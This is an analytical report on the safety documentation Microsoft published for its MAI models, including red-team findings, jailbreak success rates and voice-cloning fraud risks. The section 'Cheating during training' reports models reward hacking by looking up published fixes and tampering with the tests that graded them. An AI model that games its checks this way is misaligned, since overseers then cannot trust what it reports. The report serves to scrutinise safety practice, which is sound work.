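Microsoft AI also ran 21 tests of general knowledge, mathematics and code, and MAI-DS-R1 mostly scored within a couple of percentage points of the original. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored 87.0%, compared with 86.7% for the original. On AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, MAI-DS-R1, the original and R1-1776 all scored 73.3%. On a set of mathematics problems in Chinese, R1-1776 scored more than eight points lower than the original, while MAI-DS-R1 scored two points higher.

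A few of the coding scores changed far more, which is strange for a model that Microsoft trained on refusals and political questions. MAI-DS-R1 scored 54% on a code-completion test, while DeepSeek-R1 scored only 26%. On another coding test, which limited output to 8,000 tokens, they scored 63.2% and 53.1%. A reasoning model fails such a test if it runs out of tokens before it finishes, so MAI-DS-R1 may have done better because it reasoned more briefly. Microsoft doesn't explain the differences. These scores probably understate what DeepSeek-R1 could do with a higher token limit and better prompting.

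### Who answers for the inherited risks

The retraining mainly changed which requests the model would answer. Preserving its reasoning was good for customers, but it also means MAI-DS-R1 probably kept most of whatever dangerous abilities DeepSeek-R1 had.

On the public evidence, neither version of Microsoft's framework required it to screen MAI-DS-R1 or give it a risk level. Microsoft was trying to preserve an existing model's abilities, and its fine-tuning was far below the one-third limit it introduced in 2026.

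That leaves three parties who might answer for a severe risk in the model:

- **DeepSeek** trained the original and made most of the decisions that determined its abilities. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model this lightly doesn't normally take on the developer's duties. But DeepSeek isn't bound by Microsoft's framework, and it had no say in Microsoft's release.
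- **Microsoft** chose to retrain the model, put its own name on it and distribute it. It still had general duties under its Responsible AI program. In the card, it warns that the original's limitations remain, "including security considerations", without saying what those are.
- **Developers who use the model** are told in the card to add content filters, monitoring and human review. They can do something about ordinary harmful content, but few could test a model for help with biological weapons.

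Microsoft had tested the original model to some extent. When it added DeepSeek-R1 to Azure, it claimed in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". It mentioned automated assessments of the model's behaviour and security reviews, but didn't give enough detail to show whether anyone measured the model's usefulness for weapons or cyberattacks.

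Microsoft's best defence is that anyone who wanted DeepSeek-R1's abilities could download the original, which refused less. The Phi-3 team also used this kind of marginal-risk argument. It is persuasive as a case for releasing MAI-DS-R1, but it doesn't establish who should have checked what the model could do. Microsoft had the specialists and the weights, and it was distributing both versions. Because the retraining left the model's abilities largely unchanged, one thorough assessment of DeepSeek-R1 would have covered most of what needed checking in both.

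Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the result more confidently than the tests justify. He told a Senate committee that Microsoft had been able to change the DeepSeek model "to remove the harmful side effects", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft Employees Are Banned From Using This Popular AI App*. If he meant MAI-DS-R1, that model had still given harmful answers to about one prompt in five in Microsoft's own test.

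#### Weapons and cyber capability in the card

The card addresses weapons and cyberattacks only through HarmBench, with 42 prompts on chemical and biological threats and 52 on cybercrime. Like the Phi tests, these prompts measure whether the model produces harmful content, but not how much that content would help an attacker. The card reports no dangerous-capability evaluation and no test of advanced autonomy beyond general coding benchmarks.

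The results can't be converted into the framework's risk levels either. The classifier flagged six of MAI-DS-R1's answers in the chemical and biological category as harmful. The model could still be low risk if those answers contained only public information, but it would be at least medium risk if one of them gave an expert real help with a known weapon, and the classifier can't distinguish between these cases.

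Microsoft's published tests also didn't cover how the model behaves after someone trains away its refusals.

### The data summary and the end of hosting

Microsoft added a summary of the training data in December 2025, eight months after the release. Microsoft (2025) confirms the sizes of the two datasets, states that it used synthetic data, and gives March 2025 as the latest date of data collection. It published a similar summary for a compressed version of the model two days later.

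The summary is less informative than its long list of headings suggests. Under text data, Microsoft wrote "Not applicable" and claimed that text wasn't part of the training data, but it listed the 460,000 examples, which are text, under "other". When asked whether it used personal data, it answered only that it follows the relevant laws, and it gave much the same answer about copyrighted material.

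None of this added safety evidence. Microsoft's *Update README.md* linked the summary to the model card and made no other change to the card.

By then hosted services were already dropping the model. OpenRouter, which connects developers to models from many hosts, lists no provider on its *MAI DS R1* page after 12 December 2025. Microsoft says it retired the model from Foundry on 27 February 2026, and suggests "any DeepSeek model" in its catalogue as a replacement. That seems an odd suggestion for customers who chose MAI-DS-R1 because Microsoft had retrained it, since by Microsoft's own figures the original R1 gives about twice as many harmful answers on HarmBench.

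Hosted customers also had Azure's content filters, which checked both prompts and answers by default. People who download the weights have to supply their own filters. Few people seem to have downloaded the weights. A copy of the Hugging Face page from October 2025 showed 284 downloads in the previous month. The model's size probably explains much of this, since the files take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

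The weights remain available under the MIT licence, according to the Systems Analysis Wiki. Microsoft prohibits malicious use in the model card, but the MIT licence doesn't restrict how people use the model.

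## MAI-1-preview, MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Image-1

Microsoft published test results for MAI-DS-R1, though they left a lot out, and published much less for its next releases. On 28 August 2025, Microsoft AI launched MAI-1-preview, a language model, and MAI-Voice-1, which turns text into speech. The image generator MAI-Image-1 followed on 13 October. Microsoft AI built these models itself instead of adapting someone else's, so it couldn't rely on tests by an earlier developer.

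### What came with each release

Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* (2025), the launch post for MAI-1-preview and MAI-Voice-1, covers the speech model's speed, the chips used for the language model and job openings at the lab. It has no safety section and no link to a model card. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Image-1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025) also has neither. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its first in-house image generation model, MAI-Image-1*, Microsoft emphasised safe and responsible outputs at the launch, but the post as updated in November 2025 has no such statement.

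| Model | Safety documentation at launch | Later documentation |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-1-preview | None found | None found |
| MAI-Voice-1 | None found | Model card dated 2 April 2026, with no safety results |
| MAI-Image-1 | None found | No card found; its quality scores appear in later models' cards |

Microsoft may have covered these models in its documentation for Copilot or Bing Image Creator, so a failed search doesn't prove that it published nothing. Still, *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* (Suleyman, 2026) links a card for each model it presents (a transcription model, MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Image-2), which suggests that Microsoft AI had no card to link earlier.

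Microsoft AI offered MAI-1-preview to the public through LMArena, a website where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. Developers could also apply to become "trusted testers" and connect their software to the model. Microsoft AI planned to use the model for some text features in Copilot over the following weeks and learn from users' feedback.

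The trusted testing resembled the phased release in Microsoft's framework, in which a small group tries a model before everyone else, except that anyone could try this model on LMArena from the day applications opened. Microsoft AI wanted the testers to help it learn where the model performed well and how to improve it, but didn't ask them to look for dangerous behaviour. LMArena's votes don't test safety either, since a visitor who asks for something harmful may well vote for the model that provides it.

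### Did the 2025 rule cover MAI-1-preview?

MAI-1-preview probably stayed below the compute limit in the 2025 version of the framework, so the framework would apply only if Microsoft AI was aiming for frontier capabilities or expected the model might have them.

Microsoft AI described MAI-1-preview as a model for consumers, good at following instructions and answering "everyday queries". Following instructions isn't one of the six general abilities in the framework's definition of frontier capabilities. In an April 2025 interview with CNBC, carried by NBC San Diego, Suleyman had said it was cheaper to build models three or six months behind the frontier. He called this "off-frontier" and said Microsoft's strategy was to "play a very tight second". Under the 2025 definition, a model had to go beyond the existing frontier, so even a very close second would not qualify.

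The model's ranking fits this account. Outlook Business reports that it came about 13th on LMArena, which ranks models by visitors' votes. Those votes are a poor measure of scientific reasoning or software engineering, but a model that beat every rival at most of the six abilities would probably have ranked higher. Microsoft had to decide on screening before it knew the ranking, so the ranking could not have been part of what it expected at the time.

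There is some evidence on the other side. In the launch post, Microsoft AI also wrote that it aimed "to deliver leading models", and about 15,000 H100 chips is a lot of hardware for a modest goal. The second condition was also loosely worded. Microsoft only had to expect that a model *may* have frontier capabilities, which is an easy standard to meet for the first foundation model a lab has trained from start to finish.

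The rule as written probably didn't require a screen. The remark about leading models seems to describe a plan for later work, and Microsoft's declared strategy a few months before this model came out was "off-frontier". But this reading relies almost entirely on what Microsoft said it intended. As with Phi, the company could have settled the matter by publishing a few benchmark scores and a sentence explaining why the model needed no further assessment.

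Suleyman has since dropped the off-frontier strategy. In April 2026 he said "We must deliver the absolute frontier", with a target of state-of-the-art text, image and audio models by 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). Under the framework's 2025 version, that would have been good evidence that his teams' language models were in scope, but Microsoft had removed the test of a team's aims two months earlier.

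### The hazards of voice and image models

MAI-Voice-1 can copy a person's voice from a short recording. A criminal with such a tool could clone someone's voice from an online video and call a relative with a story about an accident. The same method could convince an accounts clerk that the boss wants an urgent payment, or get a password reset from a help desk that recognises employees by voice.

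These frauds depend on listeners not noticing that a voice is synthetic, and listeners now have few cues to help them. A reviewer in PhoneArena's *Microsoft just launched two new AI models that will make you paranoid* found MAI-Voice-1 "almost impossible" to tell from a real person. For its successor, Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) reports 2,222 responses from listening tests in 11 languages. Listeners preferred the synthetic speech in 45.5% of cases and real recordings in 44%, and had no preference in the rest. The difference of about 33 responses could easily be chance, so the test shows no clear preference for the human voice.

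Microsoft AI says on its page for the later *MAI Voice 2.1* that "two in three listeners picked a synthetic voice as the real one". If each listener chose among three clips and only one was human, random guessing would produce the same result. The page also reports a test with 4,000 listeners in which 50.3% rated the synthetic voice as equally or more human-like than recordings of people, which counts ties in the model's favour. Neither result shows that the model sounds more human than people do, because both are consistent with listeners more or less guessing. But if listeners can't tell a synthetic voice from a real one, that is enough to create a fraud risk.

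MAI Voice 2.1 is also cheap, at $22 per million characters. An hour of speech costs about $1.20, assuming 150 words a minute and six characters per word, including the space. The Flash version costs less and takes about 45 milliseconds to respond, fast enough for a live telephone conversation.

The main dangers of image models are sexual pictures of people who never agreed to them, including children, and fake photographs that people take for real. Microsoft AI promoted MAI-Image-1 for its photorealism, which is useful to designers but also to people faking evidence of an event. The risk grew with MAI-Image-2.5 in June 2026 because that model can edit existing pictures, so a user can start from a photograph of a real person instead of describing one. Microsoft put the model into OneDrive Photos, where people keep pictures of their families and friends.

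#### Why they fell outside the tracked capabilities

None of the three capabilities in the 2025 version fits these hazards well. An image generator gives little help with building a weapon, and a speech model that reads a script aloud doesn't complete tasks on its own.

The cyber category is the closest match for voice cloning, because tricking a help desk is a form of social engineering, an attack that relies on deceiving people. But Microsoft rates help with simple social engineering as only a medium risk, which doesn't delay a release. The rating could rise to high only if a cloned voice gave meaningful help with a highly disruptive or destructive attack, for instance by getting criminals into a hospital's network.

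In the 2026 version, Microsoft says its broader governance program handles risks that don't threaten national security or public safety at scale. Fraud is an example. Microsoft's *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) mentions training for older adults affected by AI-enabled scams as part of its general responsible AI work.

This division is sensible in some ways. Whether a cloned voice does harm depends heavily on who may use the service and whether the speaker consented, and a product team can control both. But the general program has no equivalent of the framework's published risk levels, and Microsoft has made no comparable promise to publish a risk rating for the voice model, even though people are far more likely to encounter a fake voice than a novel pathogen.

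### Could "harmful manipulation" reach them?

Microsoft defines harmful manipulation, one of the two capabilities it added in 2026, as a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". Fake voices and pictures can distort beliefs, and a cheap, fast model can produce enough of them to count as "at scale".

The word "strategically" is hard to apply to a speech model, because the choice of whom to deceive and what to say comes from a person or a language model. Microsoft defines the weapons and cyber capabilities by how much a model helps an "actor", but its definition of manipulation mentions only the model's own ability. Read literally, that definition excludes a model that supplies a convincing voice for someone else's plan. A broader reading would count the voice as part of the manipulation, much as the framework treats malware as part of a cyberattack.

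Even on the broader reading, the procedure would probably never get as far as the question, because these models are unlikely to be in scope. MAI-Image-2.5 has 20 billion parameters, so by the usual formula it would reach the EU's compute threshold after

$$\frac{10^{25}}{6 \times (20 \times 10^{9})} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{13}\ \text{tokens},$$

or about 83 trillion. If the model processes a picture as roughly 4,000 tokens, that means training on about 20 billion pictures, counting repeats. Microsoft hasn't published a compute figure, but this would be a huge run for an image model.

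A voice or image model that came into scope would have to take benchmarks in reasoning, tool use and software engineering. It couldn't take most of them, let alone get a frontier score. If evaluators still sent it on to the deeper assessment, they would have no risk levels to apply, because Microsoft hasn't set thresholds for manipulation.

A more promising approach is to include speech and image generators among the tools evaluators give a language model for the deeper assessment. Microsoft AI already combines its models in this way. In DuoAI, a demonstration it released with MAI-Voice-2, users talk aloud with two agents that can also make images, and developers can swap the underlying language model. Testing only a language model's written persuasion would miss a lot of what such a product can do.

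### The image cards of 2026

Microsoft's documentation improved considerably with MAI-Image-2 and then became less informative about safety. The table follows the cards for the main releases.

| Model and card date | Account of safety testing | Safety result | Preference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2, 18 March | AI Red Team; eight harm categories; tests before and after mitigation | Findings "decreased significantly"; no counts | Yes, with margins of error |
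| MAI-Image-2.5, 2 June | "Red Teams"; "multiple harm categories"; tests before and after mitigation | None | Yes |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro, 23 July | Nearly the same text as for 2.5 | None | None |
| MAI-Image-2.6, 4 September | "A range of adversarial safety scenarios"; no team named | "Broadly consistent with the prior model version" | None |

For MAI-Image-2, Microsoft describes a version of the break-fix cycle it had used for Phi. The AI Red Team attacked the model with methods ranging from plain requests to advanced techniques, and brought in experts on the relevant harms. The weaknesses that remained after several rounds generally took moderate to high effort to exploit.

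The red team's involvement suggests that Microsoft designated the model as high risk under its general program, a label unrelated to the framework's high risk level. Microsoft doesn't name the eight harm categories in the card. They presumably overlap with the risks it discusses there as common to image models, which are violent, gory and sexual content, public figures and protected material. Nothing in the card suggests that anyone tested the model for any of the framework's tracked capabilities.

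"Decreased significantly" could mean a fall from 200 findings to 100 or from 20 to 2. Even with an exact count, readers would need to know how many attacks the team tried and how serious the successful ones were to interpret it. Microsoft also writes that its evaluations of specific content areas came out "similar to comparable image generation models", but doesn't name those models or say how well they did.

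The card is much more precise about quality. Microsoft had people choose between pictures from different models and turned their choices into Elo scores, a rating system that comes from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that people prefer model A to model B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two scores. MAI-Image-2 scored 1190 and MAI-Image-1 scored 1093, so people would choose the newer model's picture about 64% of the time. Microsoft gives margins of error and separate scores for portraits, cartoons and five other kinds of image. It could report safety in the same form, for instance as the share of attacks that produced a prohibited picture in each harm category.

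The MAI-Image-2.5 card goes further in one respect, by addressing the main hazard of photo editing. It says that people shouldn't use the model to deceive, mislead or impersonate real individuals, and that filters check both prompts and outputs. However, it drops the sentence about the number of findings and gives no other result in its place. Microsoft released the model while still training it, and promised to update the card once training finished and evaluation data became available.

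In July, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026) reused almost all of this text. It still describes how people compared the pictures, but the scores that should follow are missing.

By September Microsoft had also dropped the description of red teaming. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) gives its safety results in one sentence, which compares them with the previous version. The cards for 2.5 and 2.5-Pro contain no results, so the last earlier findings are those for MAI-Image-2, which Microsoft reported without counts. All three later cards give 17 April as the start of training, so these models may be successive stages of one training run. That would make it reasonable to expect similar safety behaviour, but Microsoft would still need to publish a result for one of them.

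Outsiders could learn less from the published cards about MAI-Image-2.6 in September than about MAI-Image-2 in March, but the shorter text doesn't mean that the newer model was tested less. The red team may have attacked both models equally thoroughly, and developers often build up a standard set of tests that they can run quickly on each new version. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2e Model Card*, for a faster variant of MAI-Image-2, refers readers to the original card for safety, which is reasonable for such a similar model if the original card contains enough information.

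### The voice cards and consent

Microsoft published a card for MAI-Voice-1 on 2 April 2026, seven months after the launch. On the same day it let developers create custom voices in Foundry from a few seconds of audio. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026) sets out the conditions for cloning a voice:

1. The customer applies for access, and Microsoft reviews the application.
2. If Microsoft approves, the customer can use the cloning software.
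3. The customer uploads a recording in which the speaker consents, along with a sample of the speaker's voice.
4. The customer can then generate speech in that voice.

These safeguards are worthwhile, but they work only because Microsoft hasn't released the weights. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) lists the same safeguards for the next model.

Microsoft AI says in its launch post for MAI-Voice-2 that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible". But someone might forge the consent recording with a different cloning tool, or gain access to an approved customer's account. Microsoft may have good defences against both, such as software that compares the consent recording with the sample, but neither card describes them or reports a test in which anyone tried to get past the consent check.

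Consent also protects only the person whose voice is copied. A fraudster who pretends to call from a bank doesn't need to imitate anyone in particular and could use a licensed voice from Microsoft's library. Microsoft's code of conduct limits how customers may use the speech service, but neither card mentions a watermark or any other signal to help listeners recognise synthetic speech. Microsoft could add one in the service around the model.

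In his post of 2 April, Suleyman said that Microsoft had "rigorously red-teamed" its new models, including MAI-Voice-1. Neither the MAI-Voice-1 card nor the MAI-Voice-2 card describes any red-teaming. Under "out of scope use cases", the MAI-Voice-1 card refers to the code of conduct. Readers would expect a warning against impersonation in that section of the MAI-Voice-2 card, but Microsoft wrote only that the model "prioritizes naturalness and expressivity over latency-critical scenarios".

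### Entries that EU law explains

Several entries in the image cards probably exist because of the EU's AI Act. A developer based outside the EU has to appoint an authorised representative there before it puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, and any developer of such a model has to publish a summary of its training data. The cards include an EU release date and a link to a data summary, and those from June 2026 onwards name an authorised representative.

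These duties apply to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. A model's card may therefore name an authorised representative even if the model was outside the scope of Microsoft's framework, which depends on the stricter rules for frontier models.

Microsoft seems to have been unsure how to fill in some of the fields. In March it listed its Irish subsidiary as the developer of MAI-Image-2. By June it listed Microsoft Corporation in the United States as the developer and the Irish company as the authorised representative. Yet Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) still names the Irish company as the developer and gives only an email address for the representative. Microsoft last updated that summary on 4 September, but a model card with the same date lists the US company as the developer and the Irish company as the representative.

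Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026) has the same email address in the same place and lists the model's European release date as "Coming soon". In *MAI-Image-2* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, gave the summary's general information section, which contains these fields, 46 out of 100 for clarity and 75 for completeness.

The summaries add little about safety and can be vague about data. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 Data Card* lists the text used in training as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range that is too wide to estimate training compute from.

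The timing of EU releases may also affect when Microsoft publishes its model cards. Microsoft released MAI-Image-2.6 on 14 August 2026 and brought it to the EU on 4 September, which is also the date on the model card. Unless Microsoft had published an earlier version of the card, customers elsewhere may have used the model for three weeks without one.

The voice cards have none of these entries, although Microsoft serves MAI-Voice-2 partly from Sweden. Perhaps Microsoft considers a model that only reads text aloud too narrow to count as general-purpose. That reasoning wouldn't apply to MAI-Image-1, which does much the same job as MAI-Image-2. Microsoft released MAI-Image-1 after the EU rules took effect and offered it in every country with access to Bing Image Creator and Copilot Labs. If that included the EU, Microsoft probably had to publish a summary of the model's training data, but a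 search found none.

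## MAI-Thinking-1, the first reasoning model trained from scratch

Microsoft AI disclosed far more about MAI-Thinking-1 than about its 2025 models. Its technical paper is over 100 pages long and has a chapter on red teaming. In that chapter, Microsoft AI says that structured dangerous-capability evaluations were "out of scope for this release".

Microsoft AI's launch post, *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), describes a medium-sized model for mathematics, coding and business tasks. From 2 June 2026, customers could apply for a private preview on Foundry. By 12 August the preview was public, according to an updated post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). In blind comparisons on 1,276 tasks, raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, and the rest were ties. They preferred Anthropic's more capable Claude Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%.

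### No distillation from other developers' models

Phi-4 was trained partly on GPT-4o's output, and MAI-DS-R1 began as DeepSeek-R1. For MAI-Thinking-1, by contrast, Microsoft AI used no text written by language models in pre-training and tried to remove AI-generated pages from the material it collected. The model then learned to reason by trial and error, without first being trained on examples of another model's reasoning. Microsoft AI later trained it on solutions written by models from the company's own earlier runs.

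In the launch post, Microsoft AI argues that a model trained by imitation is tied to its teacher's design choices and adapts badly to new situations. It adds that developers can't fully understand a model's behavior unless they can account for what shaped it.

The policy also affects safety testing. MAI-Thinking-1 learned all its abilities at Microsoft, so no earlier developer had tested a closely related model. By contrast, Microsoft could attribute MAI-DS-R1's abilities to DeepSeek.

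The policy is less clear-cut in reinforcement learning. Language models wrote many of the practice tasks and judged many of the answers, and Microsoft AI's account of the training mostly doesn't name these models. A judge's scores shape the model being trained, so another developer's model could have had some influence without providing any answers to copy.

### Unsafe answers and needless refusals in one reward

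Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 for safety mainly through reinforcement learning, using two kinds of prompts. Harmful prompts are requests for something that company policy forbids, and the model should refuse them fully or partly. Borderline prompts involve a sensitive subject but have an acceptable answer, which the model should give.

Judge models score each response on whether it complies with policy, whether it helps or refuses to the right degree, and whether its tone is suitable. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores its general quality. Microsoft AI combines the scores roughly like this:

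$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\min} & \text{if the response breaks the policy} \\ \text{weighted mix of all the scores} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Microsoft AI had good reason not to simply average everything, because good writing could then have made up for harm. People often like a clear, thorough answer to a question the model shouldn't have answered. In a sample Microsoft AI checked, 87.8% of the responses that broke the policy had still received at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model.

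In the launch posts, Microsoft AI describes unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects that the same reward penalizes. An unsafe answer gets the minimum reward whatever its other qualities, while a needless refusal only loses points as one part of the overall score. Without that penalty, the model could score well by refusing anything that sounded risky. Phi-3-small, which refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts in one test, shows what can happen when safety training goes too far toward refusal.

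Most of this training went into the helpfulness and safety specialist, one of the three models Microsoft AI later combined. Microsoft AI also focused the light final round of reinforcement learning on safety, needless refusals and style.

### Tests of whether the model refuses

#### The comparison with Sonnet 4.6

Microsoft AI built its own benchmark from public safety tests, Copilot logs and prompts written by vendors. It covers eight categories: weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyber harm, self-harm, hate, sexual content, illegal content, regulated goods, and elections and politics. For each category, Microsoft AI plotted the share of highly sensitive prompts on which the model's response passed a safety judge and the share of low-risk prompts on which the model helped as it should.

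In five of the eight categories, MAI-Thinking-1 was "above and/or to the right of" Sonnet 4.6, meaning safer, more helpful or both. The largest gains were in weapons, self-harm, and elections and politics. The "or" weakens the claim, because a model could also score as safer by refusing more requests of every kind, which would make it less helpful.

The benchmark also gave MAI-Thinking-1 an advantage because it measures compliance with Microsoft's policies, which Microsoft AI had trained the model to follow, whereas Anthropic trained Sonnet on its own rules. Microsoft AI favoured prompts that its model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, so the rates don't show how often either model would fail in ordinary use.

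#### About 9,500 adversarial prompts

For a second test, Microsoft AI turned 2,500 harmful scenarios into about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. It divided them into three groups by how much the attacker transforms the request and adapts to the model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Foundational | Compositional | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 4.4% | 17.6% | 26.8% |
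| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 7.0% | 13.9% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0% | 17.4% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 15.0% | 26.4% |

Microsoft AI fairly describes MAI-Thinking-1's results as comparable to those of the two Claude models. The competing models' results include the effects of any safety filters their providers run, so MAI-Thinking-1 may have done as well with less help from filters.

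Still, the most adaptive attacks succeeded 26.8% of the time, and a real attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed with probability $1 - 0.732^3 \approx 61\%$. Attempts on the same request aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

#### Red teaming inside and outside the division

Microsoft AI's red team of safety researchers and outside annotators ran fifteen engagements during development. The testers worked through more than 2,170 scenarios, each five to ten conversation turns long, in 25 policy categories. They tested mostly in English and did not test agentic tool use, in which the model runs commands or operates other software.

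That is a large omission for this model, because Microsoft AI trained it to edit files and run commands in working code repositories, and Microsoft recommends it in the model card for running tests and fixing bugs. A conversation can show whether the model will describe a harmful action, but not whether it would carry one out during a long task.

Across the categories that Microsoft AI prioritised for fixing, attack success fell by about 22% between the version before mitigation and the final candidate. The paper gives these falls for individual categories:

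| Category | Approximate fall in attack success |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 44% |
| Hate and fairness | 43% |
| Child safety | 30% |
| Mental health | 20% |

These are relative falls, and the paper doesn't give the starting rates. Three of the four named categories improved by much more than the total, so either mental-health attacks made up much of the total or some unnamed categories improved very little. Microsoft AI gives no separate figure for weapons or cyberattacks. The samples were also fairly small. If the 2,170 scenarios were spread evenly, each engagement had about six per category.

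Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model independently of Microsoft AI. They concentrated on areas where fixed benchmarks are weakest, including automated attacks, misuse of code, mental-health harms and languages other than English. They found two main weaknesses. One automated attack method worked too well, and in less widely used languages the model sometimes produced content that it reliably refused to produce in English.

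Microsoft AI trained the model on new examples aimed at both weaknesses. It reports a "large reduction" in the first and says it closed a significant part of the language gap, but still has work to do on less common languages. It gives no rates for either. The independent testers did find problems Microsoft AI needed to fix, which is better evidence of a serious exercise than a statement that the model passed.

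### The missing dangerous-capability evaluations

Most likely, nobody ran structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities before the release. The paper describes them as out of scope for the release, not just for one team's work, and reports none in its other chapters on training and testing. Because that description appears in the part about the AI Red Team and the vendors, it could be read as limiting only what those testers did, in which case another Microsoft team may have run the evaluations. Microsoft could also have run some and kept them private, though "out of scope" would be a strange way to describe that.

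Microsoft AI doesn't explain the decision. Microsoft may have concluded that the frontier laws didn't cover the model, run a screen that found no frontier capabilities, or decided that the evaluations could wait because the private preview was small. If the last of these was the reason, it stopped applying in August, and Microsoft AI's updated post mentions no new safety tests.

The paper's standard safety benchmarks don't fill the gap. On AIR-Bench, which tests whether a model handles risky requests according to policy, MAI-Thinking-1 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 88. Microsoft AI also used the CyberSecEval cybersecurity suite, but only the parts that check whether a model writes insecure code for a programmer. Those results give little evidence of whether the model could help someone attack another person's system.

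#### Refusing is different from being unable

If two models each refuse 98 out of 100 questions about making chemical weapons, they get the same score on a refusal test, but the framework could still rate them differently. It could rate one low because it has little knowledge of chemistry, and the other high because it could guide a trained chemist past the steps where most attempts fail.

The difference between refusing to help and being unable to help matters when a jailbreak gets past a model's refusals or someone trains them away. An attacker can also break a project into harmless-sounding questions, which a model trained against needless refusal should answer. MAI-Thinking-1's good result in the weapons category is therefore evidence more of whether it refuses harmful requests than of what it knows.

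MAI-Thinking-1 may well have considerable knowledge. Microsoft AI trained it with reinforcement learning on more than 5 million problems in science, mathematics and related subjects, about 11% of them in chemistry and 2% in biology. The model scored 84.2% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. On a checked subset of SimpleQA, it scored 31, slightly above Sonnet 4.6's 29.

Phi-4's poor recall of facts was part of the case that it couldn't help much with a weapon. That argument is much weaker for a model with nearly a trillion parameters. But high exam scores don't prove that MAI-Thinking-1 could help with laboratory work, so finding out requires testing it.

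Microsoft AI was unusually well placed to do so because it had trained its science and coding specialists separately from the helpfulness and safety specialist. It therefore already had highly skilled versions of the model that had probably learned much less about refusing.

#### Cheating during training

Microsoft AI also doesn't describe any of its reported tests as a test for loss of control, but its account of the coding training contains some relevant evidence. Models in training sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means scoring well without solving the task. They searched the internet for the published fix, looked for it in the repository's history, or tampered with the tests that graded them.

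Microsoft AI restricted network access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading. Language models monitored the attempts, and people reviewed those the models flagged. Microsoft AI admits that some forms of tampering are still hard to prevent.

It treats all this as a problem of training quality, and doesn't say how often the cheating happened or whether the finished model still does it. Cheating on a coding test is very different from resisting shutdown, but it would still be a reasonable place to start an evaluation of loss of control, which became a tracked capability four months before the release.

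#### The release test Microsoft AI did use

The paper's main chapters and evaluation appendices don't mention the framework or give a risk level for any tracked capability. The model card and launch posts don't either. Microsoft AI does refer to Microsoft's responsible AI policies and describes its own release test.

Every candidate for internal release had to pass a fixed set of safety evaluations without doing worse than the previous accepted version. To set the pass mark, Microsoft AI compared the training recipes it had tried and looked for the point on the tradeoff curve where small gains in safety began to cause many more needless refusals or a large drop in quality. It defined the mark as a set percentile along that curve rather than a fixed score, so that the standard would adjust to what was achievable.

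This method is practical for refusals, since no recipe gets everything right and a fixed target soon becomes too easy. But it can't replace the framework's thresholds, because some recipe will nearly always meet a pass mark based on what is achievable, even if every recipe produces a dangerous model. The thresholds describe how much harm a model could help cause, and a model can exceed them however well it compares with its predecessors.

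### Running the screen on the published scores

Microsoft hasn't published a leading indicator assessment for MAI-Thinking-1, but the paper has enough benchmark scores for a rough version. The table matches a benchmark to each of the six abilities in the framework. These matches are a judgement, because Microsoft doesn't name the benchmarks it uses. The last column applies the rule that the best models should typically score below 70%.

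| Ability | Benchmark | MAI-Thinking-1 | Best rival in the paper | Meets the 70% rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | MMLU-Pro | 85 | 87 (Sonnet 4.6, the only rival) | No |
| Scientific and mathematical reasoning | GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 92.8 (GPT-5.4) | No |
| Long-context reasoning | LongBench v2 | 61 | 66 (Sonnet 4.6, the only rival) | Yes, on these scores |
| Spatial understanding | None found | – | – | – |
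| Autonomy, planning and tool use | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 75.1 (GPT-5.4) | Borderline |
| Advanced software engineering | SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | 58.6 (Kimi K2.6) | Yes |

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 tasks from real software projects, and Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that a model does by typing commands. Kimi K2.6 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Microsoft's 2025 definition required a model to go beyond the existing frontier, but MAI-Thinking-1 trails at least one rival on every benchmark in the table and on every other mathematics and coding benchmark that Microsoft AI reports. It beat Sonnet 4.6 by 82 to 79 on a second long-context test, but a three-point lead over one rival isn't a significant jump beyond the frontier.

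With 731 tasks, SWE-Bench Pro has a standard error of nearly two points, so MAI-Thinking-1 is effectively level with Opus 4.6, which scored 53.4. Terminal-Bench has a standard error of about five points, far too small to explain a gap of 29 points.

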